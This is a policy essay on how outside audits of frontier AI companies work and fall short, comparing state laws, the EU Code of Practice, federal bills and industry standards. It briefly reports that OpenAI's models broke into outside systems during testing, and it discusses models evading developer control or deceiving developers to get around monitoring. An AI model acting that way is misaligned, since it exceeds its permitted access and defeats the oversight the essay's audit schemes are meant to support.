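A promise to hire an evaluator is easier and less expensive to keep than a promise to change a model or delay a launch because of the evaluator's findings. The best evidence on this comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published at Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026.

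The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about identifiable models or developers, and each concerned something that could be a credible hazard according to the developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers had set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211 met them.

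The researchers looked for a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response to each of the 179 findings. A response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the findings, or 86 per cent. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

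The 86 per cent can include warnings that companies took seriously. Suppose a university team reports in March that disguised questions can get a model to help with nerve agents. If the company retrains the model in April and announces "improved safeguards" in May without mentioning the university, the case still counts among the 154, even though the danger may be gone. A company might also keep quiet about a repair to avoid helping attackers, or have good grounds to think the finding was mistaken.

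The figure could also make the companies look better than they are. The other 25 findings led to a documented response, but a company can announce a new safeguard that doesn't work. Someone would have to test the model again to find out whether the safeguard works.

Many of the reports also came from outsiders whom the companies had not invited, and companies may listen more closely to evaluators they chose themselves. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside assessments had helped shape its decisions about releasing models. Anthropic revised parts of its 2025 sabotage report after METR's questions, although this corrected a document and did not make a model safer. These examples suggest that invited evaluators have some influence, but they come from only two companies, and the first is OpenAI's description of its own conduct.

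The public record is thin partly because companies write much of it. Brundage and colleagues found that the results of outside examinations mostly reach the public through system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models. These often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. The Belfer Center's study therefore can't establish how often companies act on findings, but it shows that the public usually has no way to find out. A promise to fix problems gives little assurance to people who rely on it if they can't verify that the company kept it.

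### What a duty to respond would involve

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology and once led work on responsible AI at Meta, told the newsletter The Deep View in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen based this view on the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

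Bogen's comparison is a useful warning because audits are much better established in those industries than in AI. An auditor can tell a company that its safeguard is weak, but someone else has to be able to make the company fix it, such as a regulator, a court, a large customer or a board willing to overrule the chief executive. Under the accord, only the board has this role.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a stronger arrangement. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the verification organisation is an outside body that assesses AI companies, and a separate body oversees it. After a bad finding, the process would run as follows:

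1. The company documents what it did about the finding and why.
2. It sends this account to the verification organisation and to the body that oversees it.
3. The verification organisation tests the system again, in proportion to the problem, and checks that the repair works where people actually use the system.
4. It also checks that the repair has not damaged related safeguards.

The second test is the most valuable part. Suppose a company teaches its model to refuse questions about nerve agents in English. A retest in French might show that the model still answers them, or that it now refuses a doctor who asks how to treat a poisoned patient. The overseeing body would also hold the full report, so the company could not drop the matter without the body knowing. Under the accord, all of this is voluntary, and the company can declare the problem solved after the first step.

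A duty to publish could require less than releasing the whole report. GovAI sets out several options for embedded assessments. The least open is to keep even the existence of the review secret. A company could instead confirm only that a review took place, with its purpose and dates. The public would then have a little assurance but wouldn't know whether the result was good. At the more open end, the company could publish a response to the evaluators' recommendations, stating which ones it will adopt, by when, and who is responsible.

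Such a response would reveal few secrets and would fill much of the gap that the Belfer Center found. If a company wrote in February that it would repair a monitor by June, journalists and later auditors could ask about it in July. The company could also reject a recommendation and explain why, which would be fairer to companies with good reasons to disagree. The accord does not ask for this, but a company could easily add it to an auditor's contract.

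Internal warnings can also be ignored. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second and fourth layers are meant to prevent this by having one group check that problems are fixed and report to another. Whether they do will depend on how willing a board committee is to delay work that executives want to finish.

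### Customers, insurers, investors and reputation

Even without a legal duty, a company might hire auditors and act on their findings because others will punish it if it doesn't. The evidence that this pressure works is uneven.

Demand from business customers is a main reason companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates for ordinary security. But customers ask about what they buy, and few had a reason to ask beforehand about the internal testing in which OpenAI's models broke out.

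Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 promises supports this. They attribute the perfect result for reporting capabilities to market forces, because describing what a model can do also advertises it. Protecting the model's weights is expensive, hard for customers to see, and mostly benefits people who would be harmed if criminals stole the model. Most companies published no evidence that they did it.

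A large customer, such as a government department, might refuse to buy a model unless an outside evaluator has tested it for the customer's own purposes. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests that such a customer should learn how the model performs in its setting without receiving the developer's trade secrets, and that the same rule should apply to evaluations for insurers. An insurer could charge a company less if it passed an audit and fixed the faults. This incentive could be powerful because the insurer would lose money if it accepted a flattering report. But insurers need to estimate how likely an accident is and how much it would cost, and nobody can do either with much confidence for a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurance is still largely unproven as a way to put pressure on frontier developers.

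Investors seem willing to accept a lot of risk. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Such a warning informs investors and may protect the company if they later complain, but it does not commit the company to an audit.

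OpenAI is a more ambiguous case. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that its leaders expected shareholders or the public to care. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion weeks after the disclosures about its models, so the incidents had evidently not cut off its access to money.

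Companies have acted fastest to protect their reputations. By the end of September, after the summer's disclosures about models that broke into outside systems, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host embedded evaluators, and six companies had signed an accord that specifically mentions unintended access. Other causes may have contributed, but it is hard to believe the timing was a coincidence.

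Reputational pressure works best on what the public can see, such as a promise or a signing ceremony. OpenAI received credit in September when Altman promised "employee-like access", but when it agreed to narrower terms in November, mostly specialists noticed. If audit results stay private, a company risks little embarrassment by not fixing a fault. Publishing them would therefore strengthen reputational pressure, the only pressure that has visibly moved companies to act this year.

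### The case for voluntary commitments

The Trump administration considers the accord better than regulation. At the signing, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and elsewhere that day he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

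There are reasonable arguments for voluntary measures. Wang and colleagues, who criticize how the 2023 promises worked out, acknowledge that such measures let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. A company that invites an auditor can be more open than one that fears a lawsuit, which may provide only what the law requires. Voluntary measures can also be the same in countries whose laws differ, and they are quick to adopt. The companies that made the 2023 promises agreed on their first deadlines about nine weeks after signing, and few legislatures could have passed a law in that time.

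Making commitments quickly is most valuable if they lead to standards or binding rules. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the accord leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks's comment reads more as if the work were already done. If the administration sees it that way, companies have less reason to expect that poor audit results will lead to tougher rules.

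The companies might also create their own enforcer. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI body with similar powers could make audits depend much less on companies' goodwill. It would also need some power over companies that prefer not to join, whereas the law already requires nearly all stockbrokers to belong to the Authority.

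A September paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Bogen co-wrote, warns that under such plans companies could capture the people who check them, and that complicated rules could become "regulatory moats" that keep out smaller competitors. It adds that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. The accord fits this description fairly well, since the risks it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems they shouldn't.

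By early February 2027, outsiders should be able to see whether each company has kept its morally binding promise to name an auditor and publish a roadmap. They will find it much harder to judge the quality of the internal standards, because the companies have not promised to publish them. If a company misses a deadline, the task force can criticise it publicly, but the accord provides no penalty.

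## Which existing rules could serve as a common minimum standard?

Under the White House accord, each company writes its own internal standards, so a common minimum would have to come from somewhere else. The candidates include a standard for evaluators, three American state laws, a European code of practice, bills in Congress, and a standards body that some of the companies have discussed. Four questions help to show how close each comes to a minimum safety floor:

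- Does it set a level of safety, or only require a company to write a policy and follow it?
- Whom does it cover?
- Does it require an independent audit?
- What happens to a company that fails?

### AEF-1 and the conduct of evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. AEF-1 governs how outsiders carry out an evaluation but doesn't set how safe the company has to be.

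Much of the argument over AEF-1 concerns independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises its terms on several points:

- The check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators have to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.
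- The terms are lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- The standard cannot prevent the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluation.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with an invented brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

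Better drafting could fix most of these gaps. For example, the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would address recent jobs. Future access is harder to fix because the company controls it. Fixing it would require a rule that binds the company or a body that assigns the evaluators.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, sets out further conditions. It followed calls from several chief executives for embedded evaluators. The letter says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluation organisation, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and tell the public how they worked, what they found, what access they had and what other terms governed their work. The letter also calls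 for several evaluation organisations at each company, which should be free to say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

Evaluators adopt AEF-1 by choice. It doesn't oblige any AI company to hire them, and the Forum cannot fine a company that refuses. Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, also carries out evaluations, so the organisations that write these rules are partly setting rules for their own work. AEF-1 could still matter if a law required audits and left open how auditors should conduct them, as the Illinois law does.

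### The template that three states share

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three use the same core template, and the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

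The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) shows how the template works. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and an equally dangerous model would have to publish some basic information about the model but would not need a safety framework or an auditor.

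A large developer has to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
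- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use. The company must have thresholds but can decide where to set them, and the Act doesn't specify which attackers its security practices must be able to stop.

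In the earlier example of two invented companies, Illinois could fine Company A for breaking its own framework, because it promised that its filter would block 99 per cent of prohibited requests and the filter blocks 98. Illinois could not fine Company B on that ground, because it promised only 90 per cent and its filter blocks 92. Company A could then lower its promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Having to justify changes in public improves on a purely voluntary policy, but it doesn't prevent a company from choosing a weak rule in the first place.

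New York came closer to setting a required level of safety. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Auditors would have struggled to apply such a vague limit, but it would have been the same for every company. The amended law dropped the ban and follows California's approach.

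The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for a company that only just qualifies, with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of that. New York has the same limits, and California's is $1 million per violation. In Illinois only the attorney general can bring a case, and the Act creates no right for injured people to sue. It also doesn't let officials stop a release because they consider the model too dangerous.

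### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit, as Cooley, another law firm, points out in its comparison. The main dates are:

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | Large developers file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the cost of administering the Act |
| From 1 January 2028 | They publish and follow a framework, and hire an independent auditor every year |
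| Within 30 days of receiving an audit report | They publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report |
| By 1 January 2029, then yearly | The agency reports on safety incidents in anonymous, combined form |

A company that first becomes a large developer after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first published reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

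The auditor checks whether the company complies with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and public statements about risk. The company must follow its own framework, so the auditor must also check whether it does. This is close to the compliance review GovAI's researchers proposed in 2025, and Illinois will make it compulsory.

The required audit does not cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other parts of the Act. If a company ignored anonymous complaints from its staff, the auditor would have to examine this only if the framework contained a promise about complaints or the problem showed up in the company's internal controls.

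The Act has the following rules for the auditor:

- The auditor must have shown competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The company may pay the auditor, but not according to the result.
- The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.
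- The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The right to see documents is the biggest change from the pilots, in which a company could refuse a request without breaking any law. But "reasonably necessary" is open to dispute, and the Act doesn't define a financial interest, so a court might have to decide whether a large consulting contract counts as one. The Act also doesn't bar hiring an auditor who worked for the company a month earlier, although the report has to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people involved.

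Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the field has not agreed on any. AEF-1 and professional standards for accountants are two possible sources. The choice will matter because the Act doesn't specify how much assurance the audit must provide, so a three-week review and an eight-month one might both satisfy it.

The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and give any recommendations for preventing them. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report lists the methods, the kinds of information reviewed and the people involved, and the lead auditor signs it. Some of this covers topics that the pilots left out. For example, the framework has to describe how the company reviews risk assessments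 when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, so an auditor will have to examine how the company makes those decisions.

The company itself redacts the published report to protect, for example, trade secrets and security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use plus five years. The state officials who enforce the law are entitled only to a copy "with redactions", so they may see no more than the public does.

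An unfavourable audit doesn't lead to a penalty by itself, but if it reveals a breach, the attorney general can take the company to court. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators", and suggests they review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. A company that takes this advice too far might try to keep awkward facts out of the report, which is risky because the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company complies with its framework.

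The Act's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, so whether a similar break-in would be reportable in Illinois would depend on whether the models had deceived their developer and what the test was designed to do.

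### Objections to state rules

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, raise the most common objection in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, which is that the law adds to an emerging "patchwork" of state rules. For example, a company may have to report an incident within 15 days in California but within 72 hours in Illinois. But for frontier AI, the three laws overlap so much that a company can largely prepare one framework for all of them and follow the strictest deadline. A company could also comply with the Illinois law by following a future federal rule, if that rule requires equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports.

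More seriously, each state depends on officials who may know little about AI. In Illinois, the reports go to an emergency management agency and the attorney general, and neither is an AI regulator. These officials will rely heavily on auditors, so the auditors' quality matters even more than usual.

Other state measures, surveyed in *Key Institutional Considerations*, deal with that problem. Under California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, a state agency will recognise verification organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but no AI company has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. It bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the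 California measures. Virginia is studying whether to license verification organisations.

Connecticut's pilot may prove the most relevant to a common minimum standard. Under a law passed in May 2026, the state can select up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards that it sets. Officials in the other states mostly decide who may check a company, not what to check it against. If Connecticut's standards turn out to be specific enough that a system could fail them, other states could copy them.

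All three frontier laws also leave out harms that fall short of a catastrophe. They would not cover a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of older applicants, because it does not kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. *Key Institutional Considerations* criticises current proposals for emphasising catastrophe and argues that the same model may need an outside check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. A company could comply fully with these laws and still cause serious everyday harm, although catastrophe is a sensible place to start for a frontier company's most dangerous models.

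### Europe's code of practice

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies can use the Code or other means to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Under the Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models adequately. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

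OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it has to find its own way to show that it does.

The safety chapter comes closer to a common minimum standard than the American state laws do. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic and OpenAI have no threshold for manipulation in their own frameworks, so the chapter adds a risk that they left out.

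For each risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, explain which level it considers acceptable, and not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. An auditor could check that the tiers exist and that the company stopped when its own criteria required it to, but the company still decides what is acceptable.

Signatories must also set a security goal that specifies which attackers their protections are meant to withstand, including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. This is more specific than the duty in Illinois to describe security practices, but it does not set a level of protection that everyone tests in the same way, such as through a trial break-in by a team with a fixed budget and six weeks.

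The Code also defines reportable incidents more broadly. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if no one has been hurt, generally within five days of learning of it.

The Code requires qualified, independent outsiders to test a model for the four named risks, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched properly and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The second exception may have been realistic in 2025, when the field was very small, but it could become an excuse if companies offer evaluators too little time or money.

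These evaluations test models and don't amount to a yearly audit of how the company makes decisions. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't settle what this means in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how external assessments should work, what they should cover, or how companies should disclose and act on the results. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has held a workshop on who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator and published the workshop report as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

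The Commission can also examine a model itself. The AI Act refers to access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules would specify that this includes access to model weights, to the computers that run the model, and to every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules, welcomed the draft in April 2026 as a way to avoid long legal disputes. If the final rules keep these powers, the Commission could demand the kind of access that OpenAI and Anthropic have so far granted by negotiation.

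Companies that break the rules can be fined far more in Europe than in Illinois. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose them. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which no American state can do under the three laws above.

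The EU AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its offices in California.

Europe already has compulsory audits, as Cooley notes. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits of how they manage systemic risks. The EU could in principle add a similar duty for frontier AI companies, and the platforms' experience would help in drafting it.

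### Bills in Congress

A national law could cover all American developers. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the draft, organisations licensed mainly by CAISI would assess frontier models for catastrophic risk, and companies would face audits twice a year.

The draft would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft soon after its release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The most important objection to a federal law of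 this kind is that if Congress blocked the states and then passed weak audit rules, or let them lapse, the country could end up with less protection than Illinois alone provides.

In July, Obernolte and other members introduced a shorter bill drawn from the draft, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess large developers every six months to verify that they were mitigating catastrophic risks. The duties would vary with the size of the developer, and the bill is meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

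Because models change so quickly, assessments every six months would be more suitable than the yearly audits in Illinois. A federal licence would also reduce the risk that a company picks an unqualified firm. But licensing only determines who may carry out assessments, and someone still has to decide how much mitigation is enough. If assessors again measure each company against its own risk framework, the bill will make audits more frequent without making the results comparable.

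OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support suggests that at least one leading company could accept compulsory outside checks, though it is also consistent with a company's ordinary interest in following one national rule instead of several state ones. The bill had not become law by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

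Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

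A power to block a model would go beyond fines, and no American state has it under the frontier laws. But proving that a catastrophe is imminent would be very hard, especially before release, when nobody has used the model to hurt anyone. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten, so the October text is not the company's final position.

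Federal rules have another weakness that better wording cannot fix. The Department of Commerce would license the assessors, and a new administration could change how strictly it does so. CAISI, which is part of that department, has already lost a director because of political objections. Fixed terms of office and a duty to publish its reasons could protect the licensing body, but Congress would have to write them into law.

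### A standards body run by the industry

As far as is publicly known, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not founded the industry body they were discussing in September, after Demis Hassabis's July 2026 essay. They also have not agreed on its rules or decided whether membership would be compulsory, so its answers to the four questions are still open.

The members of such a body would know more about the technology than most legislators, and they could revise a test within weeks after a new kind of failure. The body could also set pass marks, and if it used the same test sets at every company, its results would be more comparable than those of any pilot so far.

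The main objection is that the companies would be writing the limits on their own products. For example, a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, which already represents several of them, describes how member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate" to support the work of their internal teams. This is reasonable as advice, but it would be nearly useless as a minimum standard, because a company could decide that an outside assessment was not appropriate and still comply.

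The Center for Democracy and Technology has also warned that such a body could keep out smaller competitors. If it required every member to run a $2 million test, for example, Google could easily afford it, but a small developer might have to give up. Government approval of the rules, seats for independent experts and lower fees for small companies would reduce both problems. But the more independent the body is, the less its founders can count on it to approve their releases, and they can still decide not to create it.

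### How the candidates compare

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Own policy" means that the company decides how strict its limits are.

| Candidate | Level of safety | Who is covered | Independent audit | After a failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | None | Evaluators who adopt it | Sets conditions for evaluations but requires none | No legal penalty | Published in December 2025 |
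| California's SB 53 | Own policy | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | No | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Own policy | Largely the same developers | No | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Own policy | Largely the same developers | Yes, yearly | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted, with audits from 2028 |
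| EU Code with the AI Act | Own limits for four named risks | Signatories to the Code; the Act also binds companies that did not sign | Outside model tests, with exceptions | Under the Act, fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, or withdrawal of a model | Code published in July 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Would require mitigation of catastrophic risks | Large American developers above all | Yes, every six months | Depends on the final text | Introduced in July 2026 |
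| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent catastrophic risk as the test for blocking a model | Not settled | Outside evaluators, without a licence | A court could block a model | Under revision |
| Industry standards body | Not settled | Not settled | Would test models before release | Not settled | Under discussion in September 2026 |

Procedures are the most developed part of what a common minimum standard needs. California already requires large developers to write and follow a safety framework, and the EU requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. Illinois will add a compulsory check on whether they follow their frameworks.

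Disclosure rules are also binding. California law requires companies to publish their frameworks and information about new models, and Illinois law will require them to publish their audit results. These disclosures let outsiders compare what companies promise, but they are less helpful for comparing results, because no law yet makes companies use the same tests.

The state laws and the Code require each company to set its own thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous, but none of them specifies a figure or test result at which every company must stop. New York's dropped ban would have come closest. A usable threshold would have to be more specific than "unreasonable risk". For example, it could state how much a model may improve beginners' success at a fixed set of laboratory tasks.

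No binding rule sets a common level of security either. The American state laws require companies to describe their protections, and the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity. The Code adds a list of attackers to plan for. Certificates such as ISO/IEC 27001 cover how a company manages security, but not which attackers it can keep out. Security may still be the easier of the two missing parts to write. Regulators could hire one team to attack every company's defences with the same budget and time, and require each company to stop the team from stealing its model weights. Measuring how much a model would help a terrorist is much harder, because nobody can run the real experiment.
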